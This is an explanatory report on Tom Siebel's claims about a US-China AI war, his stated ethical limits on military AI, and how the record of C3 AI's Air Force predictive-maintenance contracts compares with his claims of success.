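# Tom Siebel on the US–China AI race and military uses of AI

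## Who is Tom Siebel, and why does he say the US is at war with China over AI?

Thomas M. Siebel is an American software entrepreneur and the founder, chairman and chief executive of C3 AI. The company, based in Redwood City, California, sells enterprise AI, which is software that applies machine learning to tasks such as maintenance, logistics and fraud detection in large organizations. Its customers include the US Air Force. Since the late 2010s, Siebel has publicly argued that the United States is at war with China over artificial intelligence and must not lose.

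Siebel studied history at the University of Illinois and later earned an MBA and a master's degree in computer science there. He joined the database company Oracle in 1983, when it had 20 or 30 employees, he recalled in a Hoover Institution interview with Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. In 1993 he and Pat House started Siebel Systems, which sold software for managing sales and customer service. The company grew to $2 billion a year and practically defined its market, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), and Oracle bought it for nearly $6 billion. Siebel started C3 AI in 2009 under an earlier name. It went public in December 2020, raising $651 million (Kahn, 2020, *Tom Siebel, CEO of C3.ai, discusses failure and the future*, *Fortune*), and investors valued it at more than $10 billion.

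Siebel told Rice that an unexplained autoimmune attack left him blind in February 2025. C3 AI's *Leadership Team* page lists him as chief executive until 2025, executive chairman from 2025 to 2026, and chairman and chief executive again from 2026. He is also a director of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford.

### What he has said, and when

C3 AI, Siebel's company, was addressing the subject by October 2018, when it posted a video titled "AI, China, and the Enterprise". Probably that winter, the German weekly *WirtschaftsWoche* ran Hohensee's article *Tom Siebel's Warning to the World*. In it, Siebel agreed with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that whoever takes the lead in artificial intelligence will rule the world, saying "Putin is right." He did not yet speak of a war with China, at least in the English summary his company published.

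In a CNBC interview, apparently the one C3 AI lists under April 11, 2019, Siebel said he believed the US was at war and that "this is a war you do not want to lose." He repeated the claim on the record that July, at the London event that produced Chatham House's *Preparing for Digital Transformation*. In August, in Yahoo Finance's *'We Are at War with China' Over Cyber Technology, Says Tom Siebel* (2019), he told investors to stop watching the trade war and watch AI. By October, the podcast Technovation was summarizing his view as a "non-kinetic war over AI with China", using his term for conflict without physical attack.

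Siebel's fullest statements of this view date from 2020. In July, in *Valley veteran Tom Siebel aims for a three-peat with AI* (2020), he described AI, Chinese expansion in the South China Sea and the telecoms company Huawei as parts of one conflict. He made the argument at greatest length that autumn, in Modern CTO Podcast's *Tomas Siebel*. In December, hours after C3 AI's shares began trading, he told Kahn, "Make no mistake, we're at war with China in artificial intelligence."

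There are fewer recorded statements from Siebel on the subject after that. In June 2024 he appeared on a New York Stock Exchange podcast, NYSE's *The AI Cold War*, to talk about national defense among other things. The same year, in Runtime's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel, on a troubling AI request from DC*, the interviewer asked why so many of his customers were in or near government. Siebel said that defense and intelligence agencies were worried about China, that China was "a legitimate concern", and that "an AI war is something that we do not want to lose." In the Hoover conversation, which he and Rice recorded around the start of 2026, he named waging war as an obvious use of AI but didn't mention China. Rice was asking about American history and his own life, so the omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

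### The argument

Joel Beasley, the host of the Modern CTO Podcast, asked Siebel what he made of AI in China and the United States. Put in order, his answers come to this:

1. Whoever leads in AI will dominate the world.
2. Only the United States or China can lead.
3. China directs money and data from the top, while the United States relies on scattered free enterprise.
4. China accepts fewer ethical limits, which gives it an advantage in war.
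5. An American defeat would end badly, so AI belongs at the center of national politics, ahead of most of what Republicans and Democrats argue about.

Siebel's argument depends most on the claim about domination, which has the least support. Putin's remark is an assertion by a head of state, and Siebel says he believes it but adds no evidence. His wording of the remark has also changed. In Hohensee's article, the future ruler of the world is whoever takes the lead in AI. By the time of the Chatham House event, Siebel was quoting Putin as saying "whoever wins the war on AI", so the quotation now assumes the war that he uses it to prove.

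A lead in AI would bring world domination only if it were both decisive and lasting. Some people believe it would be, because they expect machines to surpass human intelligence altogether, but Siebel told Hohensee in an interview that he did not expect this, at least in creativity. At Chatham House he talked instead about Chinese satellites that could destroy the 24 GPS satellites and leave Western forces unable to navigate, communicate or shoot. That would be a disaster, but the threat comes mainly from satellites, not AI. His 2024 statement to Runtime is much easier to defend. He said that armies and carmakers alike will be at a disadvantage if they fail to work out how to use AI. That is a good reason to invest in the technology, but it doesn't show that the leader would dominate the world.

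His view that the contest has two serious entrants is more widely shared. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Hoover, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Beasley had suggested that Canada was also a contender. Siebel did not address this, although a year earlier he had credited Canada and the United States with much of the underlying technology.

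### How much was China spending?

The picture of Chinese planners pouring money into AI depends on Siebel's spending figures, which vary. In one answer to Beasley, he said China was spending as much as $60 billion that year "on AI research", then a few sentences later said $70 billion. At Chatham House in 2019, he had put the figure at $20 billion a year, going to $60 billion, and said the money was for "the tools of war".

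He gave no source on either occasion. The most likely source is a speech by Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then in charge of intelligence on the Air Force staff at the Pentagon. As Military.com reported in *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Jamieson estimated total spending on AI systems in China at $12 billion in 2017 and at least $70 billion by 2020. Even if correct, the estimate covered AI systems of every kind, so it does not show what China spent on research, let alone weapons. MIT Technology Review found that the figure had circulated in Washington as a projection of Chinese government spending, and that nobody seemed to know where Jamieson had got it.

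The most careful estimate from the period is far lower, at $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion of civilian spending for 2018. Acharya and Arnold (2019), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published it in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. China publishes no total for AI, so they began with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which show $63.3 billion of public research and development across all fields. They then took two large funding programs that describe their projects, estimated what share of each went to AI, and applied those shares to the national totals. The share was 1 to 3 percent for basic research. For applied research and development it was 3 to 10 percent, depending largely on whether fields like robotics and "smart" infrastructure are counted as AI.

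Defense spending was harder to estimate because the ministry does not itemize it. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of the ministry's unexplained science spending was military, which they thought highly unlikely, and that about 60 percent of it went to research and development. If the military spent up to a tenth of that on AI, the total was at most $2.7 billion.

The two upper ends total $8.4 billion. Siebel's $60 billion would have been nearly the entire reported public research budget for all fields of science. His figure was for 2020 rather than 2018, but spending would have had to grow about sevenfold in two years to reach it. Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in their central estimate of "a few billion dollars", but they were more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions. They counted only government research, not spending by Chinese companies.

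The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, disagreed with Acharya and Arnold. It held that government spending on AI was clearly in the tens of billions, and pointed to at least two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion. But CNAS counted everything national and local governments would spend to carry out China's AI plans, and a commitment to invest is different from a year's research budget. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded American research center, found less AI money than Acharya and Arnold had in the Chinese grant programs it could examine, and concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the wider civilian total. So $70 billion may be defensible as a very broad total that includes private business, but it looks several times too high as a figure for government research.

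The evidence on military spending gives Siebel's critics less support. CSET later examined public contracts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and found that about 1.9 percent of those from April to November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. It estimated that the PLA was spending, at a minimum, more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment. The Record reported that this was roughly what the US military was spending. MIT Technology Review had earlier suggested that the United States might be ahead in military AI spending. CSET's minimum is far below the $20 billion for "tools of war" that Siebel described in 2019, but China is still a serious rival if it spends about as much as the Pentagon on military AI.

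### Planners, garages and guardrails

Siebel says that China's state planning commission sets the direction and everybody follows in lockstep, while American research goes on in garages in Palo Alto and storefronts in the Bronx. He calls this the ultimate test of two political philosophies. He also told Beasley that the Chinese are well educated, work hard and can succeed. He often cites *AI Superpowers*, a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and says that it predicts they will.

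Yet he does not expect them to. In the July 2020 interview, he bet on free markets. He said Xi Jinping's government needed economic growth and had none, and predicted that it would collapse under its own weight as the Soviet Union did, but it is still in power more than six years later.

Siebel's bet that scattered enterprise will beat planning fits awkwardly with his alarm about China, because if he is right, Washington can largely leave AI companies alone. He has leaned both ways on how much the government should do. When Beasley asked whether the country could rally around AI as it had around the space program, Siebel wanted a leader to set a goal, as Kennedy did with the moon, but said that the effort need not be "federally driven with federal money". By December he was urging the incoming Biden administration to commit more resources to military and intelligence AI.

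Bernice Lee, a Chatham House research director who shared the platform with him in 2019, doubted that the type of political system settles the matter. She borrowed an example from the economist Larry Summers: the United States moved from farming to industry with a great deal of government intervention, including the GI Bill, which sent returning soldiers to college. Robin Niblett, who chaired the event, added that plenty of authoritarian states had failed to take advantage of the digital revolution. The idea of innovation starting in garages is also out of date. Ferguson describes the corporate race in 2026 as one between a handful of companies, limited only by money and physical constraints.

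Siebel agreed with Beasley that the Chinese state can take whatever data it likes from companies and citizens, and he listed this as China's first advantage. Such data probably helps with face recognition or consumer apps. It is less obvious how records of what people buy and whom they message would help an air force predict which engine part will fail, the kind of problem C3 AI works on for the Pentagon.

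Siebel told Beasley that Western militaries avoid letting a machine pull the trigger, but that China will build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He said these weapons would be "highly efficacious" but would sometimes make enormous mistakes that killed anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of people. Even if the two governments' policies differ that sharply, a weapon that may kill a million people by accident is a doubtful asset to the side that owns it. Siebel counts it as an advantage without explaining why its mistakes would not hit China's own forces or start a war that China did not want.

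Siebel is vague about what defeat would involve. He says Americans would be "very sorry" and that the story "does not end well". His most specific warning, from July 2020, is that if China owned the world's 5G networks, it would have a copy of every call. That is a reason to be careful about who builds phone networks, but it does not explain what losing the AI race would mean or how anyone would know it had happened.

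### War, race or competition

At Chatham House, Niblett questioned the word "war" and suggested that "cold war" might be more accurate. Siebel answered that China had taken the personnel records of 21 million people from the US government, including everyone who had applied for a security clearance, and was penetrating the electric grid every day. "If this is not war, what is it?" he asked. Niblett said he would be highly surprised if the United States were not doing exactly the same. "No doubt," said Siebel, but he then objected that China's actions were a documented fact, while the claim about the United States was speculation.

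Stealing personnel files is espionage, which countries have always practiced in peacetime. Planting code that could switch off another country's electricity is closer to what Siebel means by war. But both are hacking, and neither shows that the US and China are at war over AI. Siebel combines the hostility shown by the hacking with Putin's claim about the stakes, and applies both to a competition over technology.

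There is a good case for calling that contest a race without calling it a war. China's stated aim is to be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. According to CSET's study of the PLA's contracts, Chinese leaders see AI as the key to a world-class military, hope it will give them asymmetric advantages over the United States, and are already buying the equipment. The Pentagon would be negligent to ignore this. American officials can discuss the problem in cooler terms than Siebel's. A 2025 Reagan National Defense Forum panel, *Deterrence by Design*, was subtitled "Advancing AI for Competitive Advantage Over China". It included a Pentagon under secretary, the admiral who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, and Stephen Ehikian, then C3 AI's chief executive.

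Critics think even the word "race" does damage. MIT Technology Review reported experts' warnings that fear of falling behind could shift American money from basic research to military AI, lead to export controls that hurt American firms, and cut off the international collaboration behind much of the field's progress. Ferguson worries that neither of the two races has any meaningful regulation and that there is little sign of an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing. The Cold War superpowers signed such agreements, so hostility alone does not rule them out. But a president who has told the public that coming second means domination by the enemy will have trouble persuading them to accept limits that bind both sides.

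The word "war" implies an enemy and a final result, whereas competitors can compete for decades and agree on rules along the way. It also makes staying out seem like a kind of desertion. Siebel asked Hohensee why some American companies refused to work with the Pentagon while cooperating with China on AI, which is a harsher criticism if the two countries are at war.

He also told Beasley that Americans had invariably united in wartime, above all in the Second World War, and that it might take another war to end their present divisions. He called this a sad story and said that nobody hoped for it. Although he had said half an hour earlier that the US was already at war with China, he now spoke of a future war, and hoped that "when it happens" the country would not already have lost out in AI, space technology and cryptology.

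## Which military uses of AI does he support, and which does he refuse?

Siebel supports most military uses of AI, including work close to targeting, as long as a person makes the final decision. He says he has turned down two government requests on ethical grounds. Both were for software for judging people, and neither involved a weapon.

### The work he accepts

When Runtime asked about his government customers, Siebel began with aircraft maintenance, which he called the largest primary use of AI in the Department of Defense. He said C3 AI also does a lot of work on military logistics, which involves moving a lot of supplies through hostile places where ports and shipping lanes are "disappearing in real time". DefenseScoop (2022) reported that defense and intelligence customers were also using C3 AI's products to model missile trajectories, spot insider threats (employees who might leak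 secrets or do damage) and help decide who gets a security clearance.

He also limits which customers he will serve. "We're proud to serve democratic governments and governments that support human rights", he told Kahn. That condition apparently ruled out China early. According to C4ISRNET's *Could Artificial Intelligence Save the Pentagon $15 Billion a Year?* (2019), Siebel had been turning down Chinese government requests for help with AI for several years when Pentagon representatives contacted him in 2015. This account presumably comes from Siebel himself. In April 2019 he gave state-approved theft of intellectual property as a more commercial reason for staying out of China.

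In the same interview he argued that Silicon Valley owes the government its technology. He said federal spending had helped build many of its companies, yet they were reluctant to help with defense and intelligence. He praised the heads of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft for standing up to employees who objected to such work.

The background to this was Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it until 2018, when it pulled out after an uproar among its employees. The program continued with Palantir and other companies, as Stratton and Kehrt reported for The War Horse, a military news site.

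Siebel is right that federal money did a great deal for the industry, but that doesn't oblige a company to accept every project the government proposes. He evidently agrees, since he has refused some himself. Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in other areas. So he and Google both accept some defense work and refuse the rest, but they disagreed about whether Maven was acceptable.

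### A person in the loop

Siebel described his main limit in two ways in 2020. He told Kahn that C3 AI had no issue with supplying the US military as long as a human remained "in the loop" in any system the company helped deploy. The phrase usually means that a person must approve a system's decision before it takes effect. That autumn he told the Modern CTO Podcast that it was a "pretty good idea that the machine should not be pulling the trigger", and that autonomous weapons would lead somewhere very bad very quickly.

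The trigger rule covers only the decision to fire. The human-in-the-loop rule covers everything C3 AI helps deploy, but it doesn't specify how much the person has to do. With Maven's current software, for example, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software flags objects of interest in images and human analysts remain responsible for checking its labels, a task it makes quick and straightforward. An analyst who confirms labels all day is in the loop, but the software has chosen most of what the analyst looks at, and a tired person may approve nearly all of it.

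Siebel has also asked for laws. In October 2020 he said "if government does not regulate, we will be sorry". Moore (2020), in *This A.I. CEO says if governments don't regulate technology*, reported that Siebel was deeply concerned about the harm AI could do in military action and criminal punishment. In 2024 he told Runtime that no agency could inspect the millions of algorithms that companies produce each year. He preferred to outlaw particular uses of data, such as perpetuating social bias or interfering in elections, but he listed no military uses.

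### The two requests he turned down

Siebel told Runtime that one of the three large armed services asked C3 AI for a system to decide whom to assign and whom to promote. It would have covered about a million and a half people, including reserves and retired veterans. He told the service's under secretary that C3 AI could build the system but wouldn't, and advised the service not to build it either, because the records were biased. A model trained on past promotions would repeat their bias, so whatever the question, he said, the answer would be "white, male, went to West Point". He said he had refused similar requests from private companies.

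In the other request, someone Siebel described as almost as senior as anyone in the US government asked whether C3 AI's system could identify "extremists" in the American population. Siebel objected that nobody had defined "extremist", and wondered aloud whether it might mean a white Christian man. He replied that he was uncomfortable with the conversation and was the wrong person to ask. He thinks the next vendor said yes.

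Siebel is the only source for both stories. He named no agency, official or date, which makes them close to impossible to check.

If Siebel's account is true, it is evidence against what he told Beasley in 2020, when he said that the Pentagon kept strict ethical guardrails and, as one example, that it avoided using AI to decide promotions and assignments. By his own account, one of the services asked him for exactly that. The request may have come after 2020, but he says the supplier objected and the customer needed persuading.

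C3 AI's work on security clearances is hard to reconcile with the first refusal. A clearance decision is also a judgment about a person, and it can strongly affect a military career. If the software learns from past decisions, it could repeat old prejudices, as Siebel fears with promotions. He could point out that clearance applicants agree to an investigation and that officials judge them against published criteria, whereas nobody had defined "extremist". A system may also only gather the file for a human adjudicator. But Siebel told Runtime that the promotion system's problem was its data, and human approval does not remove bias from data.

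### Targeting

Runtime asked Siebel whether C3 AI prohibits the use of its technology for facial recognition or weapons targeting. He answered that the US government was very sensitive about AI ethics and that his company turned down applications it found troubling, and then he told the personnel story. In the published interview, which Runtime edited and condensed, he did not say whether C3 AI prohibits use for targeting.

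Two years earlier, his company had been trying to win targeting work. In July 2022 C3 AI announced that it had joined Raytheon's bid to build the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, or TITAN, an Army ground station. TITAN takes in data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, then finds and tracks threats so that long-range weapons can hit them. C3 AI was to supply the software that runs other companies' AI models on the station, including in the field, where connections are unreliable. In the announcement, C3 AI promised "automated target recognition" and to help operators "prosecute a target", and Siebel said the work would support critical national security interests.

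Target recognition means classifying what sensors detect, such as telling a tank from a truck. A Hoover Institution essay on military AI treats it as the origin of almost every AI-enabled military system. The U.S. Army wanted its TITAN ground station to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, and paid Raytheon and Palantir $36 million each to build competing prototypes. According to Nesaw's *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (2024), Palantir won the next phase, worth $178.4 million, in March 2024, beating Raytheon's side, which included C3 AI.

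TITAN's operators still decide what to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and the bid was consistent with what Siebel had said in 2020. The military calls the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result a kill chain. Siebel objects to automating only one step, the decision to attack, so his limit still allows AI to be used in the others. Going by what he had said and done, he could have accurately told Runtime that his company does not prohibit targeting but requires a person to make the decision.

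He had already discussed the subject in March 2022 as a guest on the podcast Eye on A.I. (2022). The episode description lists "military target acquisition", which means detecting and locating a target, among the AI projects he discusses. The description doesn't include whose project it was or what part a person would play. He may well have had the TITAN bid in mind, since C3 AI announced it four months later.

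In an October 2023 interview with Fortune India, *For All Its Merits, AI Has a Darker Side*, Siebel predicted that AI would play a central role in kill chains, "making decisions without human intervention". He disliked the prospect. Asked what good would come of AI, he named a few benefits and then turned to its darker side, where he listed kill chains alongside the rationing of health care. He didn't say that only China would use AI this way, though three years earlier he had been sure that the West would not.

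### Do Western militaries avoid autonomous weapons?

Siebel told Beasley that "everybody stays away" from letting the machine pull the trigger, and by "everybody" he meant the Pentagon and Western Europe. But Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons since 2012, does not ban autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

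Under the Pentagon's rule, a commander can exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on. Nobody has to approve each shot, so Siebel's rule is stricter. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In 2026 the Pentagon moved further from Siebel's description. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the AI company Anthropic drop contract terms that kept its models out of mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. He wanted permission to use the models for "any lawful purpose" and threatened action that could cripple the company. According to SecurityWeek, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that OpenAI, xAI and Google had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which was a big change from Google's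 position in 2018.

There are also signs of American work on autonomous weapons. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, described a secret American program to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The command was still taking shape two months later, when a memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Turse criticized the plans for an "utter lack of oversight" (*Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, 2026).

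Siebel's claim that "everybody stays away" no longer describes the US government, which has threatened a supplier for insisting on much the same limit as his. The threat doesn't prove that American forces let machines choose whom to kill, because demanding permission for something is different from doing it, and "autonomous" can also describe drones under close human direction. So far, armed forces have mainly used AI to process data and speed up targeting.

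China's declared policy on autonomous weapons sounds stricter than America's, but it would ban almost nothing. At UN talks in Geneva in 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. The United States has opposed a binding ban. China defines the banned weapons so narrowly that they must, among other things, be impossible to stop once started and kill indiscriminately, and few militaries would want such a weapon. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which would still allow many kinds to be built.

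China has accepted a limit like Siebel's on nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. The joint statement is not a treaty and neither side can inspect the other, but Siebel's claim that ethical constraints do not bind China now needs at least this exception.

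Less is known about what the Chinese military does in practice. CSET's study of its contracts shows that it buys AI and autonomous equipment, but not how much its commanders leave to machines. Siebel gave Beasley no example of a Chinese weapon that fires by itself, and spoke instead of what China "will build". The contrast between the two countries is easier to defend as one of public scrutiny. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public and reporters could cover the dispute, while a Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the PLA openly.

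### Can he want both victory and limits?

Siebel believes that losing to China would be a disaster, and also that China's lack of scruples gives it an advantage in war. If both are true, every limit the United States keeps makes losing a little more likely, which looks like a reason to drop the limits. Michael's complaint about Anthropic is similar. The company had offered exceptions for particular uses, such as a drone swarm, and he replied that he couldn't predict everything the military might need AI for over the next 20 years.

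Siebel has a good reply on the extremist request. He wants the United States to win because it protects individual liberty, and software that sorts citizens by their opinions would damage that liberty. It also would not obviously help defeat China.

Weapons are a harder case, and Siebel's best answer is to give up the idea that having no limits is an overall advantage. Much of AI's military benefit comes before anyone fires, from keeping aircraft fit to fly, getting supplies delivered and getting intelligence read in time. Requiring a human to approve firing would preserve those benefits, and the human could catch some of the enormous mistakes Siebel expects autonomous weapons to make. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, has made a related argument. Fortune (2026) reported that he called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said that large language models, the kind of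 AI behind chatbots, were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. He had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google in 2018.

This answer works less well when there are only seconds to respond. Warships have long carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may be too slow, and Siebel's rule would forbid them if he meant it literally. Attack drones raise the same problem when jamming cuts their radio link, though an exception for them is harder to justify. Shanahan's objection could also stop applying, since it depends on how reliable the machines are now. Siebel has not said whether he would still want a person to pull the trigger if the machine made fewer mistakes.

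## What has C3 AI sold to the US military, and does it work?

C3 AI's main military product is software that forecasts which aircraft parts are about to fail. The Air Force has made it the official tool for that job and had committed about $120 million to it by August 2025. It probably helps, but nobody has published a measurement of how much, and Siebel's figures go well beyond the evidence.

### How predictive maintenance works

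Armed forces mostly maintain equipment either on a schedule, which means discarding some parts that still have plenty of life in them, or by waiting until something breaks. Predictive maintenance uses sensor and repair data to forecast which part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. On an aircraft it goes roughly like this:

1. The software collects sensor readings, such as temperature and pressure, along with repair records that show when parts failed.
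2. A model learns which patterns in the data tended to come before past failures.
3. The model reads the latest data from each aircraft and estimates the risk that a given part will fail soon.
4. If the risk passes a set threshold, the software sends an alert. A mechanic inspects the part, or orders a spare and fits it at a convenient time.

C3 AI's product shows the condition of each aircraft and forecasts which spare parts each base and depot will need, according to a company announcement that ASDNews published as *US Defense Department Awards C3.ai $95M Contract Vehicle to Improve Aircraft Readiness*.

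The model can raise a false alarm or miss a failure. After a false alarm, mechanics may spend hours removing a healthy part, use up a spare that another aircraft needs, and ground a plane that could have flown. A missed failure can lead to a canceled mission, an aircraft stranded far from its base or, at worst, a crash. Lowering the alert threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

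Because failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 pumps will fail next month, and a model catches 8 of them but also flags 5 percent of the healthy ones, about 50 of its roughly 58 alerts will be false. The alerts are still worth checking if each check takes ten minutes and a failure could bring down the aircraft, but not if every check means taking an engine apart.

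### From the E-3 to PANDA

The Pentagon approached Siebel in 2015, shortly after opening the Silicon Valley office now called the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which was set up to buy technology from commercial companies. C3 AI had a contract 90 days later, C4ISRNET reported. Its first project involved the E-3 Sentry, a surveillance and command aircraft designed in 1958. The Air Force had about 40 of them.

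C3 AI had no sensor data for the E-3, so it worked from written maintenance logs, flight logs, pilots' notes and records of things like oil inspections. Its software extracted facts from the text and looked for those associated with later failures. Siebel explained that a mention of high temperature might be significant, though a mention of temperature alone meant little. He said the system went live in six months and cost "a couple million bucks".

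The C-5 Galaxy transport came next, followed by awards for the F-15, F-16, F-18 and F-35 fighters. In late 2018 C3 AI made an unsolicited proposal to put the entire Air Force fleet on its system. It got a larger agreement, though not yet one covering the whole fleet. In January 2020 the company announced a five-year deal through DIU, worth up to $95 million, under which any armed service or other federal agency could order its aircraft software. The federal award record dates the agreement to October 2019 and lists it as sole source, meaning no other company competed for it.

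This work led to PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, which C3 AI developed with the Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office. The Air Force later named PANDA its "system of record" for predictive maintenance, probably in 2023, making it the service's official tool in place of a collection of separate ones. In *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*, an Air Force article, Hardin wrote that maintainers of 16 types of aircraft were using PANDA and that it routinely generated more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts. Hardin did not say over what period or how many were correct, and, as the pump example shows, a large number of alerts is not evidence of accuracy.

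### What the Air Force has actually ordered

In May 2025 C3 AI announced that the Air Force had raised the contract ceiling from $100 million to $450 million, through October 2029. The ceiling limits what the Air Force may spend but doesn't commit it to spending anything. The Air Force commits money through task orders, each for specific work at its own price. The first task order under the new ceiling, which C3 AI announced a few days later, was for $13 million, less than 4 percent of the increase. It covers extending PANDA to more aircraft and more kinds of sensor data.

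From 2019 to about August 2025, the Air Force obligated, or legally committed, about $120 million under the agreement, according to HigherGov's *HQ0034209P001*, a commercial copy of the federal award record. That is 27 percent of the $450 million ceiling and an average of about $20 million a year. To reach the ceiling by October 2029, the Air Force would have to commit nearly $80 million a year from then on. The record puts the original ceiling at $95 million, so the company's $100 million is probably a rounded figure.

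In June 2026 Siebel could not say whether orders were speeding up. On an investor call that month, recorded in *Q4 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a UBS analyst asked how the $450 million contract was progressing. Siebel thought it was a $100 million contract. When told it had grown, he said "Oh, did it?" and promised to find out. He said he had not followed the details of the business for the past four quarters, and he was not chief executive for much of that time. Still, the announcement of the $13 million order a year earlier had quoted him, and its subheading mentioned the $450 million. He had also spent the previous couple of months reorganizing C3 AI, including its federal business, so he would probably have heard if Air Force orders had been growing fast.

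Later company announcements don't settle the matter. C3 AI's September results, *Turnaround on track* (2026), named several defense customers among 22 new agreements. The Air Force was not named, but the list was incomplete and included the "U.S. Department of War", which could cover it. EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026) reports that in December C3 AI withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The company attributed this to a shift to a new product, C3 Code, not to anything involving the Air Force.

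### Other defense and intelligence customers

Company announcements and federal records confirm several other customers, mostly without saying what they paid:

- The Marine Corps and the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, signed agreements in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to C3 AI.
- The Army used C3 AI's aircraft software on Black Hawk and Apache helicopters, according to the company's announcement in ASDNews.
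- US Space Command, the F-35 program office and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, were using its products by the end of 2021, C3 AI said.
- The Pentagon's research and engineering office ordered a $2 million prototype in January 2026, which HigherGov's *HQ0883269E003* lists as competitively awarded and fully funded.

C3 AI has also worked as a subcontractor. HigherGov's *P139524-1* shows it receiving about $822,000 for software on a much larger Pentagon data contract.

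In December 2021, C3 AI announced a five-year "$500 Million Agreement" under which any Pentagon agency could buy its products for modeling and simulation. That is the largest figure attached to the company's defense business, but C3 AI reported no orders, and the figure is presumably a ceiling. The agreement is due to end about now unless the Pentagon has extended it. Adding the $500 million to the Air Force's $450 million would give a misleading total of nearly a billion dollars of military work.

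There is less evidence for three other possible customers: the Missile Defense Agency, the US Navy, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles security clearances. The 2021 announcement mentioned missile trajectory modeling but did not name the Missile Defense Agency. C4ISRNET's list of early awards included the F-18, which the Navy and Marine Corps fly, but did not say which service was the customer. Fortune India named the DCSA as a customer, but C3 AI's announcement said only that its clearance software was in use, not which agency was using it.

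### The claims of success

Siebel and C3 AI have described the results of the aircraft work in several ways, and DIU has published its own figures. None of the claims comes with a published baseline from which the improvement was measured.

| Claim | Who made it | Which aircraft | Measured or forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 28% fewer unscheduled maintenance events | DIU fact sheet, reported by C4ISRNET | E-3 | Described as demonstrated |
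| 40% more aircraft available | Siebel in 2019, citing the Air Force secretary's staff | Whole Air Force fleet | Forecast |
| $15 billion saved a year | DIU, reported by C4ISRNET | All Pentagon aircraft | Forecast |
| Billions saved a year | Siebel in 2023, to Fortune India | Not stated | Siebel said the Air Force could measure it |
| 25% more aircraft in the air on any day | Siebel in 2024, to Runtime | Not stated | Not stated |
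| Up to 25% more availability | C3 AI in 2025 | Air Force fleet | "Potential" |

The E-3 result is the best supported, because it concerns a particular aircraft and comes from a government office. But DIU had sponsored the project and was presenting it as one of its successes, so it was not neutral. "As much as 28 percent" also sounds like the best result rather than the average.

C4ISRNET reported that C3 AI demonstrated the 28 percent reduction in breakdowns within six months, but Siebel said it took six months to bring the system live. If both are right, C3 AI had almost no time to measure a drop in breakdowns on working aircraft. The 28 percent may instead be an estimate, based on old records, of how many past failures the model would have caught. That is a reasonable way to test a model, but it assumes that mechanics would have acted on every alert in time and had the parts they needed.

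Even a real fall in unscheduled maintenance would not show that total maintenance had fallen, because replacing a part before it breaks turns an unscheduled job into a scheduled one. This is usually an improvement, since mechanics can choose the time and have the spare ready, but false alarms could leave them with more work overall.

The claimed gains in aircraft availability have become smaller over time. C4ISRNET could not confirm the 40 percent estimate, which is hard to believe. About 30 percent of Air Force aircraft could not deploy on a given day in 2019. A 40 percent increase in the other 70 percent would have made 98 percent of the fleet ready, leaving almost no aircraft in the depot for overhauls or upgrades. By 2024 Siebel was saying "we can get 25% more aircraft in the air". A year later his chief technology officer, Ed Abbo, said only that the system had the potential to raise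 availability by up to 25 percent if the Air Force used it at full scale. Abbo's claim is more careful, and it implies that the Air Force has not yet had the full benefit.

Siebel has presented a forecast of savings as fact. In 2023 he told Fortune India that the Air Force was already saving billions each year and could "directly measure" the figure. DIU's $15 billion figure was an estimate of what the Pentagon might save each year if it used the software on all its aircraft. That would be about a sixth of the nearly $90 billion the Pentagon spends annually on maintaining weapon systems of every kind, including ships and ground vehicles.

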